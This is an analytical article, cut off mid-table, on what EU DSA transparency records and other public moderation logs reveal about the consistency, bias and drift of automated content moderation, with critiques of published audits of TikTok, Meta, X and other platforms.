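# What public decision logs can reveal about the consistency of AI content moderation

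## What moderation logs record and what they can be used to test

Content moderation is the work of finding posts, accounts and product listings that break the law or a platform's own rules, and then acting on them: removing them, ranking them lower, attaching a warning, suspending the person behind them. Large platforms lean heavily on software for it. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, obliges platforms to file their moderation decisions in a public database. That database took in 3.8 billion decisions from 367 platforms over the latest 180 days, about 21 million a day, and software alone made 43% of them, according to the European Commission's *Welcome to the DSA Transparency Database!*

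A moderation log is a record with one entry for each moderation decision. The EU database is the largest public one. Some Reddit communities also publish their logs voluntarily, and the social network Bluesky broadcasts its moderation labels in real time. On federated networks such as Mastodon, where independently run servers exchange posts, many servers publish a list of the other servers they block.

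Outside auditors might use these logs to check whether a platform's automated moderation treats similar posts alike, makes more mistakes with some groups of users than with others, or has changed over time. How useful a log is for this depends on what it records, and much moderation leaves no entry.

### From post to log entry

Moderation often starts with a classifier, a program that scores a post for how likely it is to contain something the rules cover. A second program turns the scores into actions. Bluesky's system is unusually open to inspection. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial classifier that gives images scores between 0 and 1 for about a hundred visual concepts. A rule engine, whose code Bluesky published in 2024, then attaches a self-harm label if the self-harm score is at least 0.96. An image that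 scores 0.95 doesn't get the label under that rule, and neither outcome requires a human to look at the image.

Cases that software could not settle used to go to human reviewers, and many still do. This is changing quickly at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 the company was testing tools built on large language models to sift posts and enforce its rules, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Language models had already taken over half of human review requests, according to a Financial Times report cited in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). For certain types of content, AI was to handle 90% of tasks by the end of the year. Meta said in a statement carried by RTÉ that people will still review content and that AI "doesn't replace human judgment".

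Anyone can also notify a platform of a post they think is illegal, and the platform must then decide on it, with or without software. An action that no outside notice prompted is called an own-initiative action. For at least six months after a decision, the affected user can complain to the platform, which must not settle the complaint by automated means alone. The user can also take the dispute to an outside settlement body.

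A platform files an entry in the EU database only when it restricts something. It files nothing when a classifier gives a post a low score or a reviewer leaves a reported post up. The platform answers the person who sent the notice and includes the notice in a total in its next periodic report. It counts successful appeals in a separate total, but the original entry stays the same because the filing format in the European Commission's *API and Schema* has no field for a later reversal.

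The same format does separate automated detection (software found the content) from automated decision (software decided what happens to it), and the decision can be recorded as "fully", "partially" or "not automated". These categories are useful but crude, because a ten-year-old keyword filter and a 2026 language model both count as fully automated. A platform could replace the first with the second without changing what it records in this field.

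### The kinds of public record

An EU statement of reasons is the entry an online platform must file each time it restricts content or an account. It gives the type of restriction, the legal or contractual ground, a category, some dates and the role of automation. Platforms have had a lot of freedom in how they fill it in. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) counted 33 content-related fields in January 2024, only eight of them mandatory in every case.

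A transparency report is a platform's periodic publication of its moderation totals. It includes information missing from the database, such as notices received, complaints, decisions reversed after a complaint, and the platform's own accuracy figures for its automated tools. The format used to vary between platforms. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, a standard template took effect in July 2025, and platforms published the first reports using it in February 2026.

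Opt-in community logs come mainly from Reddit, where volunteers run each community with the help of bots. Some communities make their internal moderation logs public. These logs list approvals as well as removals, so readers can use them to find disputed cases, where at least two moderators, human or bot, took opposing actions on the same item.

A public label stream is a running feed of the tags that a Bluesky moderation service attaches to posts and accounts. Apps use these tags to decide which posts and accounts to hide or show with a warning. Anyone can subscribe to the label stream and to a parallel feed of the posts.

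Server block lists name the servers that a Mastodon administrator has blocked or restricted, often with a brief explanation. Each entry covers a whole server, so the lists contain little information about how individual posts were moderated.

| Record | The moderated content | Posts nobody acted on | Later reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU statements of reasons | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Transparency reports | Absent | Absent | Totals only |
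| Opt-in community logs | Entries point to the item, whose text may be gone | Not in the log, though visible in the community | Visible when a moderator undoes an action |
| Public label streams | Retrievable unless the post has disappeared | Visible in the separate feed of posts | Visible as withdrawn labels |
| Server block lists | Absent, though the blocked server may still be online | Absent | Visible only by comparing dated copies |

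The largest log, the Transparency Database, is also among the least informative about posts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the database does not contain the moderated content and refers researchers who need it to a separate access procedure.

The EU records exist because the law demands them. In the final text of the Digital Services Act, from the Council of the European Union (2022), these are the articles that matter for an audit:

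- Article 15: online intermediaries publish a report on their moderation at least once a year, with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools.
- Article 16: hosting services let anyone notify them of illegal content, and must decide on notices in a non-arbitrary and objective manner.
- Article 17: hosting services give the affected user a statement of reasons for each restriction.
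- Article 24(5): online platforms send those statements, without personal data, to the Commission's public database.
- Article 37: very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, undergo an independent audit every year.
- Article 40: very large online platforms give data to regulators and to vetted researchers who study systemic risks.
- Article 42: very large online platforms report every six months, and break down their accuracy indicators by official EU language.

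Article 17 does not apply to "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which covers much of what people call spam. It also does not apply to orders from public authorities, or where the platform has no contact details for the user. Micro and small enterprises are generally exempt from filing in the database. Article 15 has no matching exception for spam, so as written, the rules could allow a platform to count a million spam removals in its transparency report without filing any of them in the database.

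### Four properties and the data each one needs

Reporting consistency means that two records of the same moderation activity agree. It is the easiest property to test because it doesn't require access to the moderated content. The two records only need to cover the same period and territory and count the same unit in the same categories. The new template made the last condition easier to meet because, as the European Commission points out, the categories and keywords in the database now match those in the reports. Agreement between the two is evidence about a platform's bookkeeping, but not about whether its decisions were right or even-handed.

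Outcome consistency means that similar content receives similar decisions under the same rule. To test it, an auditor needs the posts, or a reliable way of matching similar ones, along with the rule in force at the time and the decisions to leave posts alone. If two users upload the same image and the platform removes only one copy, the database records the removal but not the decision to leave the other copy up, so the inconsistency is not visible. Matching entries by category does not solve this, because a category can cover very different posts. The most common category in the EU database is currently "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", and two posts under that heading may have nothing in common.

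Moderation is biased when error rates or treatment differ between groups of users, languages or viewpoints in ways that differences in content do not explain. The standard terms for measuring bias include base rate, precision and recall. The base rate is the share of all posts that break the rule in question. Precision is the share of posts the platform acted on that did break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform acted on. An auditor can estimate precision by judging a sample of the posts the platform acted on again.

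Recall is much harder to estimate because it requires a random sample of everything people posted, and most of that sample will be harmless. Singh and colleagues drew 1,000 random posts from Bluesky and judged 27 of them unsafe, so they had only those 27 from which to estimate recall. Testing for bias requires a sample like this for every group being compared, and it requires knowing which group each post belongs to. In the EU database, however, even the language of the content is an optional field.

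Drift is a change over time in how a system decides the same kind of content. The cleanest test would be to run the same posts through the system on two dates and compare the results. If that isn't possible, an auditor can judge random samples from both dates by a single standard. Either way, the auditor also needs a history of the platform's rules, because a platform that rewrites its nudity policy will intentionally decide nudity cases differently.

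### What a count of actions leaves open

Most public logs provide counts, but comparing removals in Polish with removals in German, or this month's removals with last month's, often fails for reasons that a short formula can show.

L = n[p·TPR + (1−p)·FPR]·r

Of n posts, a share p (the base rate) break the rule. The platform acts on a fraction TPR of these (the true positive rate, or recall) and mistakenly acts on a fraction FPR of the innocent posts (the false positive rate). If a share r of all its actions end up in the log, the number of logged actions is L = rn[p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR].

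The formula assumes that each post receives at most one action and that right and wrong decisions are equally likely to be recorded. Even with these simplifications, it has five unknowns on the right and a single number on the left.

On an imaginary platform, languages A and B have the same base rate of 2% and a complete log (r = 1). The software works well in A and badly in B.

| | Language A | Language B |
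|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Rule-breaking posts | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Recall (TPR) | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Correct actions | 18,000 | 1,200 |
| Wrong actions | 980 | 980 |
| Logged actions | 18,980 | 2,180 |
| Actions as a share of posts | 1.90% | 2.18% |
| Precision | 95% | 55% |

An innocent post in language B is ten times as likely to be penalized as one in language A, and a rule-breaking post is four times as likely to stay up (40% against 10%). These errors roughly cancel in the total number of actions, so someone with only the log and the number of posts would see action rates of 1.90% and 2.18% and conclude that the platform treats the two languages about equally. The platform could also report exactly 18,980 and 2,180 actions in its transparency report and pass a test of reporting consistency.

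The scenario is plausible. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the company's AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and often take down posts that they should not. Meta replied that in its latest tests the more advanced systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more actual violations. Both accounts can be true, because average performance can be good even when performance in one language is poor. In the example above, precision is 91% over the two languages together but only 55% in the smaller one, because the larger language supplies nine tenths of the actions.

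Action rates can also differ between languages that the platform treats equally. Suppose a third language has the same recall and false positive rate as language A, but a base rate of 4%. Its action rate is 3.7%, nearly double that of language A, though the platform is no harsher on anyone. Precision can mislead too. With the same recall and false positive rate but a base rate of 0.2%, precision drops to 64%, because there is less rule-breaking to find and about as many innocent posts that could be flagged by mistake. A gap in precision between two groups is a reason to look further, but it does not establish bias until somebody has compared the error rates.

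An auditor who knows n, trusts that the log is complete and can judge a sample of the actioned posts can estimate the false positive rate with modest effort. In language A, about 5% of the 18,980 actions are wrong, which is 980 mistakes among roughly a million posts, or 0.1%. The auditor can't estimate recall this way, because the 18,000 correct actions could be 90% of 20,000 rule-breaking posts or 50% of 36,000, and reviewing the logged posts can't show which. A log that comes with the posts' content can therefore support fairly firm conclusions about wrongful removals, but to measure missed violations the auditor has to look at posts outside it.

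### Three changes that look alike

Comparisons over time have the same problem. Suppose the monthly count for language A falls by about a quarter, from 18,980 to about 14,480. Users may be breaking the rule less often, with the base rate down from 2% to 1.5%. Users may be behaving as before, but a new model has cut recall from 90% to 67.5%. Or neither has changed, and the platform may now be recording only 76.3% of its actions. All three explanations produce the same drop to within a few entries, but only the change in recall is drift.

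What users post changes constantly, and elections, wars and spam campaigns can change it abruptly. To rule out such changes, an auditor needs the number of posts and some estimate of the base rate at both dates, but the EU database contains neither. A platform may publicly announce a change in how it makes decisions, as Meta did with its move to language models, but the announcement rarely gives the day when software replaced people in enforcing a particular rule.

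Changes in recording are the easiest of the three to overlook, but they can also be the easiest to catch because someone usually documents them. On 1 July 2025 the European Commission changed the database's filing format to match the new report template. The category "Pornography or sexualized content" disappeared, and "Scope of platform service" became "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". A monthly chart of pornography decisions would therefore fall to zero that summer even if every platform kept moderating as before.

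The database's retention policy makes long comparisons harder still. The European Commission keeps the daily files available for download for 18 months, then moves them to internal storage and leaves only aggregate statistics on a public dashboard. An auditor who starts a study of drift in December 2026 can download individual entries back to about mid-June 2025, roughly two weeks before the categories changed. Earlier entries have to come from copies that other researchers saved.

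## The first 100 days of the EU's database of moderation decisions

The Transparency Database opened on 25 September 2023, and two research teams soon downloaded large parts of it. One studied entries from eight social media platforms over the first 100 days. The other studied ten days of entries from every very large online platform that was submitting them at the time. Much of what they found concerns how platforms fill in the database's form, so this section describes the form first.

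### What one entry contains

The current form has 35 fields. The European Commission requires eleven of them in every entry, along with at least one of the four fields that record restrictions on the visibility of content, payments, access to the service or the account. Other fields become mandatory depending on the answers. A platform that relies on its terms of service or on a law must cite the specific ground and explain why the content violates it.

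The entry below is invented, but the wording of its ground and its facts comes from statements that TikTok filed in November 2023.

| Field | Entry | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of restriction | Removal of content | At least one of four types |
| End date of restriction | Blank, meaning indefinite | No |
| Legal or contractual basis | Incompatible with terms and conditions | Yes |
| Contractual ground | "Harassment and Bullying" | Yes, for this basis |
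| Explanation | The video breaks our rule on harassment | Yes, for this basis |
| Category | Cyber violence | Yes |
| Keyword | Blank | No |
| Content type | Video | Yes |
| Language | Blank | No |
| Date of posting | 2 March 2026 | Yes |
| Date of decision | 2 March 2026 | Yes |
| Territory | All 30 countries of the European Economic Area | Yes |
| Source | Own voluntary initiative | Yes |
| Automated detection | Yes | Yes |
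| Automated decision | Fully automated | Yes |
| Facts and circumstances | "The decision was taken pursuant to own-initiative investigations." | Yes |
| Platform's own identifier | A string of letters and digits | Yes |

This entry shows an outsider that software found a video and removed it across 30 countries on the day the user posted it. It doesn't include what the user said, to whom or in what language. If the software also removed a joke between two friends that day, the platform could file a second entry that differs only in the last line.

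The form leaves out the content, the user's name and any link to the post. The identifier in the last line only has to be unique within the platform, so only the platform's staff can use it to find the case. The European Commission also leaves out the user's options for appeal because it says they concern only that user.

Products are a partial exception. A marketplace can now add an item's barcode number, so an auditor could check whether several marketplaces acted against the same product. But the field is optional, and a marketplace that keeps the product on sale doesn't file a record.

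### What eight platforms filed

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353.12 million statements that eight social media platforms filed between 25 September 2023 and 2 January 2024. These made up less than a quarter of the database. In that time, Google Shopping filed more than a billion statements, the fashion retailer Zalando filed nine, and Wikipedia filed none.

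| Platform | Statements (millions) | Per logged-in user | Time from posting to decision | Most common automation entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 184.8 | 1.36 | 89% same day | Automated detection, fully automated decision (92%) |
| Facebook | 79.1 | 0.31 | 72% within a week | Automated detection, partially automated decision (99%) |
| Pinterest | 60.3 | 0.49 | 71% over 30 days | No automated detection, partially automated decision (98%) |
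| YouTube | 19.3 | 0.043 | 71% over 30 days | Automated detection, decision not automated (51%) |
| Instagram | 8.1 | 0.031 | 82% within a week | Automated detection, partially automated decision (93%) |
| Snapchat | 1.1 | 0.011 | 81% within a week | No automation (74%) |
| X | 0.47 | 0.008 | 100% same day | No automation (100%) |
| LinkedIn | 0.04 | 0.001 | 90% within a week | Automated detection, decision not automated (64%) |

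TikTok filed nearly 180 times as many statements per logged-in user as X. This doesn't mean TikTok was 180 times as strict. The researchers divided by users because the platforms do not publish how many posts they receive, but someone who uploads five videos a day gives moderators more to do than someone who only watches.

On average across the eight platforms, 79% of statements restricted the visibility of content, 18% restricted accounts and 3% restricted access to the service. On Facebook and Instagram, however, more than half of the statements restricted accounts. None of the 353 million statements recorded a restriction on payments, which is odd because YouTube pays many of its creators and moderates what they can earn from. The form allows several restrictions in one entry, and the Commission's current sample entry contains four, but none of the eight platforms entered more than one.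 If a creator lost both a video and the income from it, the database might therefore show only the loss of the video.

The form platforms fill in makes the timing figures flawed. When a platform suspends an account, the "date of posting" can be the day the user opened the account. If Facebook suspends a ten-year-old account over something its owner wrote that morning, the entry can show a delay of ten years. More than a fifth of Facebook's statements had delays of over 30 days, but the data don't show how many of these reflect slow decisions and how many reflect the age of the account.

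Platforms also filed some statements days after making the decisions. X filed its first statements a week late, on 3 October. TikTok at first filed on the day of each decision, but in the second half of the period its average delay grew to as much as eight days. An auditor looking for drift should therefore sort statements by decision date, since sorting by filing date could place a change at TikTok in the wrong week.

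### Entries that do not add up

Trujillo and colleagues checked the data by looking for entries that were implausible in themselves and by comparing the database with the transparency reports that the same platforms had published around October 2023.

Some oddities have innocent explanations. Snapchat attributed a few hundred statements to "trusted flaggers", organisations with official status for reporting illegal content, when no EU country had appointed any. Snapchat runs an in-house programme of the same name and probably confused the two.

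YouTube's figures are harder to explain. It filed about 113,000 statements on a typical day but 732,000 for 5 October, nearly all of them about advertisements it said it had disabled without any automation. The researchers found this implausible. Staff may have made a small number of decisions about advertisers, which software then applied to thousands of ads. YouTube should arguably have recorded that as partial automation.

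X's entries were the strangest. X marked 99.8% of the content it moderated as synthetic media, a content type meant for material such as AI-generated images, and put most of it in the category for pornography. It cited illegality as the grounds for every entry, while the other seven platforms cited their terms of service for more than 99% of theirs.

X's transparency report for 28 August to 20 October 2023 lists about 56,000 actions on content, nearly half of them for violent speech, and about 2 million actions on accounts. X filed only 466,400 statements in the database over the whole 100 days, a period nearly twice as long. Part of that gap could be lawful, because 95% of the account actions concerned spam and platform manipulation, much of which Article 17 exempts. But the exemption can't explain why violent speech, the largest group of content actions in the report, hardly appears in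 the database.

Pinterest's report and its statements in the database agreed most closely. TikTok reported that it had removed 45% of violating content automatically, excluding ads, but the comparable figure in its statements was 95%. TikTok's report covered only September 2023, so the periods barely overlap, but TikTok would have had to double its automated share within weeks for both figures to be right. LinkedIn's gap was smaller, with 99% in the report and 85% in the database, and a real change over the autumn could explain some of it.

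All these comparisons test reporting consistency, not the quality of the decisions.

### Ten days of reasons

The 100-day audit used a reduced version of the data that left out the longest free-text fields, but Kaushal and colleagues read the free text. They checked whether the form and the entries met the requirements of Article 17, using 131 million statements filed between 19 and 28 November 2023. The statements came from 16 platforms, including shops, app stores and a map service.

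The platforms based 99.8% of these statements on their own terms of service and 0.2% on illegality. These shares do not measure how much of the content was illegal, because the same listing or image could count as illegal on one platform and as a breach of terms on another, depending on how each fills in the form. Amazon filed violations of German laws on packaging and electrical equipment as breaches of its terms. The most common "legal ground" in X's statements was "NsfwAdultContent", which looks like an internal label and is not the name of any law. AliExpress's was "Illegal Content". An optional field lets platforms mark a breach of terms as also illegal, but among the eight social media platforms only Snapchat used it, in 12% of its statements.

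The free text was rarely more informative. Facebook cited section 3.2 of its terms in every statement based on those terms. Facebook and Instagram used only two sentences between them to describe the facts of the case, one for content and one for accounts. Google Shopping pasted the same paragraph into 99.5% of its statements, and TikTok used the sentence quoted in the table above in 98.5% of its own. AliExpress was the exception, writing specific explanations, mostly in Chinese, for about 173,000 statements, for instance that a product looked too similar to another company's logo.

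Kaushal and colleagues found that the form covers everything Article 17 requires except information about appeals. They were less satisfied with how platforms used it. Article 17 requires a "clear and specific" statement, and a user who receives only a template can't easily tell which part of a post broke the rule or dispute the decision. The researchers stopped short of calling the templates unlawful because the question was new. Platforms must also remove personal data before filing, so some users may have received a more specific notice than the one in the database.

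Templates make the free text no more useful to an auditor than the category for finding similar cases, and they seem to remain common. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examined 25 recent statements from 25 platforms. In 18 of them, or 24 on a stricter reading, no free text explained why the content broke the rule. The sample is tiny, and a language model did the coding with Brandes checking its work, but the result is in line with the much larger study from 2023.

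In the ten-day sample, platforms took an average of 458 days to act on content posted before the database opened on 25 September, and 3.9 days on content posted afterwards. Splitting the posts by that date would have produced a large gap even if every platform had kept working at the same speed. A post from after 25 September could be at most about nine weeks old when the sample ended on 28 November, while an older post could have been online for years. Kaushal and colleagues describe the difference as a significant speeding up and suggest that platforms may have been preparing for the new law. To test whether platforms' speed had changed, they would have needed to compare posts of the same age from two periods, each with the same amount of time for the platform to act.

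### The automation field at X and Meta

Studies of AI moderation that use the database depend on its two fields for automated detection and automated decision. Early totals suggested that most moderation was automated. Drolsbach and Pröllochs analysed the first 60 days and found that automated moderation predominated on every platform except X. However, Trujillo and colleagues point out that more than 60% of that data came from TikTok, so the totals mostly described TikTok's moderation.

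X recorded no automated detection or decisions in any of its 466,400 statements. But X wrote in its transparency report that machine-learning models flag posts and sometimes act on them directly. According to the same report, software took 36.5% of the actions on content and 74.3% of those on accounts, or about 1.5 million automated actions in 54 days.

X could in theory have filed only the decisions its staff made, although Article 17 does not exempt automated ones. This is hard to believe because X also recorded the same date for the post and the decision in every case, so its staff would have had to review each of the 466,400 items on the day it was posted. At least one of the fields is probably wrong. X may have entered "not automated" by default or copied the decision date into the field for the posting date, but the database does not show which.

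Meta's case is more a matter of how it defines full automation. The company reported that between late April and September 2023 it automatically removed 46.7 million pieces of unpaid content from Facebook and 75.1 million from Instagram, which were 94% and 98% of all such removals. It also said that its AI typically removes or demotes a post when the AI's confidence that the post breaks a rule is high enough. Yet Facebook and Instagram filed no decisions as fully automated and recorded nearly all of them as partially automated.

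The Commission's guidance defines a fully automated decision as one where "the entire decision-process was carried out without human intervention", but it doesn't define the decision process. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that Meta counts the work of people who check the accuracy of its tools as human intervention. They disagree, and consider a decision fully automated if no person looked at the particular post or account. Their reading seems better, because people write the rules and train the models on every platform, and if that work counted as human intervention, the option "fully automated" would never apply. TikTok evidently defines human intervention more narrowly than Meta does, since it chose that option for 92% of its statements.

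The same patterns were still there two years later, so the newness of the system probably doesn't explain them. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the second half of 2025. X still marked nearly all its statements as not automated and dated practically every decision to the day the content was posted. Facebook and Instagram together filed about 237 million statements, none marked as fully automated, while Meta's transparency reports continued to describe extensive automation.

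Outsiders can't use the database to compare automated with human decisions on X, Facebook or Instagram. The database lists no automated decisions for X. On Facebook and Instagram, "partially automated" appears to cover both posts that software removed alone and posts that software flagged for a person to judge.

Even with access to the posts themselves, an auditor could not tell whether software or people made mistakes more often. Suppose the auditor obtains 1,000 posts that Facebook removed with "partial" automation and finds that 92 removals were mistakes. If software decided 900 cases with an error rate of 10% and people decided 100 with an error rate of 2%, software would account for 90 of the mistakes and people for 2. But error rates of 8% for software and 20% for people would also produce 92 mistakes, 72 by software and 20 by people. To distinguish these scenarios, the auditor would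 need Meta's internal record of who or what decided each case.

Meta's move from human reviewers to language models may not show up in this field either, because Meta appears to read the guidance in a way that could count both as partially automated.

YouTube, LinkedIn and Snapchat use a wider range of values, so it is at least possible to compare their automated and human decisions. The comparison would need care, because a platform may let software decide the obvious cases and send the doubtful ones to people. The human reviewers could then make more mistakes simply because their cases are harder.

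### What the Commission changed in July 2025

Trujillo and colleagues ended their audit by proposing that the Commission make the form's keywords mandatory, distinguish actions against accounts from actions against content, record synthetic media separately from the content type, and define the levels of automation more precisely and use them for detection as well.

The Commission revised the form on 1 July 2025, after an open consultation with civil society groups, researchers and companies, according to slides from the software conference FOSDEM. Besides renaming and deleting categories, the revision added categories for cyber violence and consumer information, many keywords, and the barcode field for products. The new form includes none of the four proposals. Keywords are still optional. The list of content types still lacks "account" and still includes synthetic media alongside text and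 video. Automated detection is still a yes-or-no question, and the Commission's change log lists no changes to either automation field.

Platforms also still rely on broad categories, as Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, had already found around the 2024 European elections. The database's form may be part of the reason. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compared the database's categories with the rules in platforms' terms and found that the two partly cover different subjects. Some of that evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a language-model classifier that agreed only modestly with a single human annotator. But if the mismatch is real, stricter enforcement alone won't fix the catch-all entries, because a platform has to choose "other" when its rule fits none of the specific categories.

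## Looking for changes in moderation around the 2024 European elections

EU citizens elected a new European Parliament between 6 and 9 June 2024. This was the first major European election under the Digital Services Act, and the largest platforms reported taking special measures for it. If the Transparency Database can reveal drift at all, a change that platforms describe should be one of the easier kinds to detect.

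In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi, Trujillo and Cresci examined the statements that eight platforms filed between 1 March and 31 October 2024 and found no meaningful sign that moderation changed around the elections. They had reached the same conclusion with fewer methods in a workshop version, *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025). For the later paper, they also read the platforms' own risk assessments and sorted the platforms by how much the elections had affected them.

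| Platform | Statements (millions) | Average per day | Impact of the elections, from the platform's risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 646.1 | 2,640,000 | Middle |
| Instagram | 300.8 | 1,230,000 | Higher |
| Facebook | 260.2 | 1,060,000 | Higher |
| Pinterest | 81.9 | 334,000 | Lower |
| YouTube | 36.3 | 148,000 | Higher |
| Snapchat | 2.3 | 9,400 | Middle |
| X | 0.63 | 2,600 | Middle |
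| LinkedIn | 0.29 | 1,200 | Lower |

Both versions give a total of 1.58 billion statements, but the platform figures add up to only 1.33 billion. The difference affects whether volume appears to have risen or fallen in the last 100 days, which contain 573 million statements, or 5.7 million a day. That daily average is about 10% higher than in the months before if the total is 1.33 billion, but about a sixth lower if it is 1.58 billion.

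### Trends in three phases

The researchers split the eight months into a pre-electoral phase (1 March to 5 June, 97 days), an inter-electoral phase (10 June to 17 July, 38 days) and a post-electoral phase (19 July to 31 October, 105 days). They left out the four election days and 18 July, when the new Parliament elected the president of the European Commission. For each platform, they counted the statements per day and calculated the average delay between posting and decision, because extra effort could lead to more decisions or faster ones.

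The phases do not suit the question well. False claims about how to vote do the most harm shortly before people vote, but those weeks come at the end of a phase that began in March. The middle phase started after the polls closed, and only members of parliament voted on 18 July.

Daily counts are noisy, so the researchers broke each series into a trend (the slow movement), seasonality (regular patterns, such as quiet weekends) and residuals (whatever is left). They then measured the slope of the trend and how much it stood out from the noise:

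Trend Strength Index = 1 − Var(Residuals) / Var(Trend + Residuals)

Var is the variance, a measure of how widely values spread around their average. If the trend has a variance of 3 and the residuals have a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated, the index is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A value near 1 means the series moves smoothly, but the index doesn't measure the direction or size of that movement.

The slope of the daily counts rose from the first phase to the second on six of the eight platforms, all except LinkedIn and YouTube, and it rose most on Facebook. On most platforms it fell in the third phase. Instagram, X, Pinterest and Facebook also had high index values in the middle phase. The researchers considered these changes modest, but they set no threshold for a meaningful change and had no election-free year for comparison.

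The rise and fall may partly come from the method. The researchers standardized each series, which normally means dividing it by its own standard deviation, and their description suggests that they did so separately for each phase. If a platform filed 1,000 more statements every day than the day before, for all eight months, its counts would vary less over the 38-day middle phase than over the 97-day first phase. Dividing by the standard deviation would therefore make the middle slope look about two and a half times as steep as the first. The slope would then drop again in the 105-day last phase, even though the daily increase had stayed the same. Noise would weaken this effect, which would be strongest on platforms with a high Trend Strength Index.

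In the middle phase, Pinterest's average delay grew and Facebook's shrank. The researchers suggest that the extra workload slowed Pinterest, while Facebook coped thanks to automation. But they measure delay as the age of the content at the time of the decision, and Pinterest seems to sweep through old and new images together. Its average could therefore also have grown because its sweeps reached further back, even if staff and software worked as fast as before.

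### Comparing curves that are out of step

Platforms might have reacted to the same events at different times. Dynamic time warping compares two curves in a way that allows for this. It stretches and squeezes the time axis to line the curves up as closely as possible, then adds up the differences that remain. If two platforms have the same bump in activity a week apart, a day-by-day comparison gives a large difference and dynamic time warping gives a small one.

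The platforms' daily counts were fairly similar in the first phase and less similar in the second. In the third, some moved closer together while Pinterest and TikTok moved away. The researchers take this as a sign that platforms responded according to how serious they thought the risks were. But the method only compares the shapes of the platforms' counts with each other. If TikTok purged spam accounts in June and no other platform did, its counts would also move away from the others.

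Average delays also rose on several platforms from late August, which raised the possibility that platforms had left election posts up and dealt with them afterwards. To check, the researchers plotted the date of each decision against the date of the post. A late clean-up would appear as a cluster of autumn decisions about June and July posts. They found such a cluster only at LinkedIn, and rejected the idea for the other platforms. The plots rule out a massive clean-up, but a few thousand old posts would be hard to see on a platform that files more than a million statements a day.

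### Change points and the news

A change point is a date on which a series moves to a new level and stays there. The researchers searched for change points with an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), which divides a series into segments so as to minimize

the total error within segments + β × the number of change points.

In the simplest version, the error is the sum of squared distances from each segment's average. Suppose a platform files 100 statements a day for 60 days and then 130 a day for 60 days. As one segment, the series has an average of 115 and an error of 120 × 15² = 27,000. Splitting it in the middle reduces the error to zero but adds one penalty, β, so the algorithm makes the split if β is below 27,000. "Pruned" refers to a shortcut that discards dates that can no longer be part of the best solution. The user chooses β, and if it is low, the algorithm will mark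 ordinary fluctuations as change points.

These were the dates that came up most often, with the events the researchers linked to them:

| Date in 2024 | Series | Platforms | Suggested event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 June | Number of statements | Instagram, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X | EU sanctions on Belarus |
| 19 July | Number of statements | Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn | Worldwide computer outage after a faulty CrowdStrike update |
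| 10 April | Delay | Instagram, TikTok, X | European Parliament vote on migration and asylum |
| 29 July | Delay | Instagram, LinkedIn, X | Intensified conflict in Gaza and the West Bank |
| 3 August | Delay | Facebook, X, YouTube | Intensified conflict in Gaza and the West Bank |

The researchers found the dates first and then searched for events on or just before them, which makes a match easy to find. Suppose events important enough to count happen on two days a week, and a match is an event on the date itself or either of the two days before. A random date then has a 64% chance of a match. If such events happen on four days a week, the chance is 92%. The threshold for importance was probably low, since a round of sanctions on Belarus met it, and the conflict in Gaza could be matched to almost any week of 2024.

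The proposed explanations are also weak. The CrowdStrike outage might have caused a burst of posts, but a change point marks a lasting shift, and the researchers had removed short spikes beforehand. It's unclear why sanctions on Belarus would change how much Pinterest moderates. 19 July is also the day after the Commission president's election, so someone looking for an election effect could just as easily have attributed a change on that date to the election.

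The table lists X on all three delay dates, yet both versions of the study report that its delay was zero throughout, and a series of zeros has no change points. Perhaps a few of X's entries had small delays, which standardizing then scaled up to match the other platforms' delays. Without X, only two platforms share each of those dates.

The dates also all fall a multiple of five days after 1 March (40, 120, 140, 150 and 155). Five random dates would do this about once in 3,000 tries. The paper doesn't name its software or settings, but a likely explanation is a default setting in ruptures, a common Python package. According to ruptures' *Linearly penalized segmentation (Pelt)*, users can save computing time by having the algorithm consider only every k-th point, and the default in ruptures' *Pelt* is every fifth. If the researchers kept that default, the change dated 29 June could have happened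 a few days earlier or later, so matching it to the news of that exact day makes little sense.

A grid like this also makes change points on different platforms more likely to coincide, because it leaves only 48 possible dates. If each of the eight platforms had five change points scattered at random, chance would produce about two dates shared by three or more platforms, so the three-platform matches are unremarkable. The chance of five platforms sharing a date would be only about one in 40, so the shift around 29 June could well have a common cause. That evidence is weaker if the algorithm found eight change points per platform, because the chance would then be about one in five.

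The cause is unknown. It could be the summer holidays, which change what people post. It could also be new rules or reporting software, since the start of a half-year is a natural time to introduce them and a change made on 1 July would also appear at 29 June on a five-day grid.

An auditor could narrow this down by comparing the entries before and after the date. A change in record-keeping would often show up as a template sentence that appears overnight, a category the platform had never used, or a different delay between decision and filing. The researchers compared entries this way for unusual single days but did not report doing so for the change points.

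### Eight unusual days

Many platforms had days with far more statements than usual, or with much longer delays. The researchers ranked these peaks by how far they rose above the surrounding values and examined eight of the top 15. For each, they compared the day's statements with those from the two weeks before and after by category, content type, stated ground and automation.

| Platform and date | How the day differed from routine days | Link to the elections |
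|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, 8 May | Mostly fake job offers instead of advertisements | Unclear |
| TikTok, 10 May | Mass suspension of accounts, with generic reasons | Unclear |
| X, 27 June | No difference | None found |
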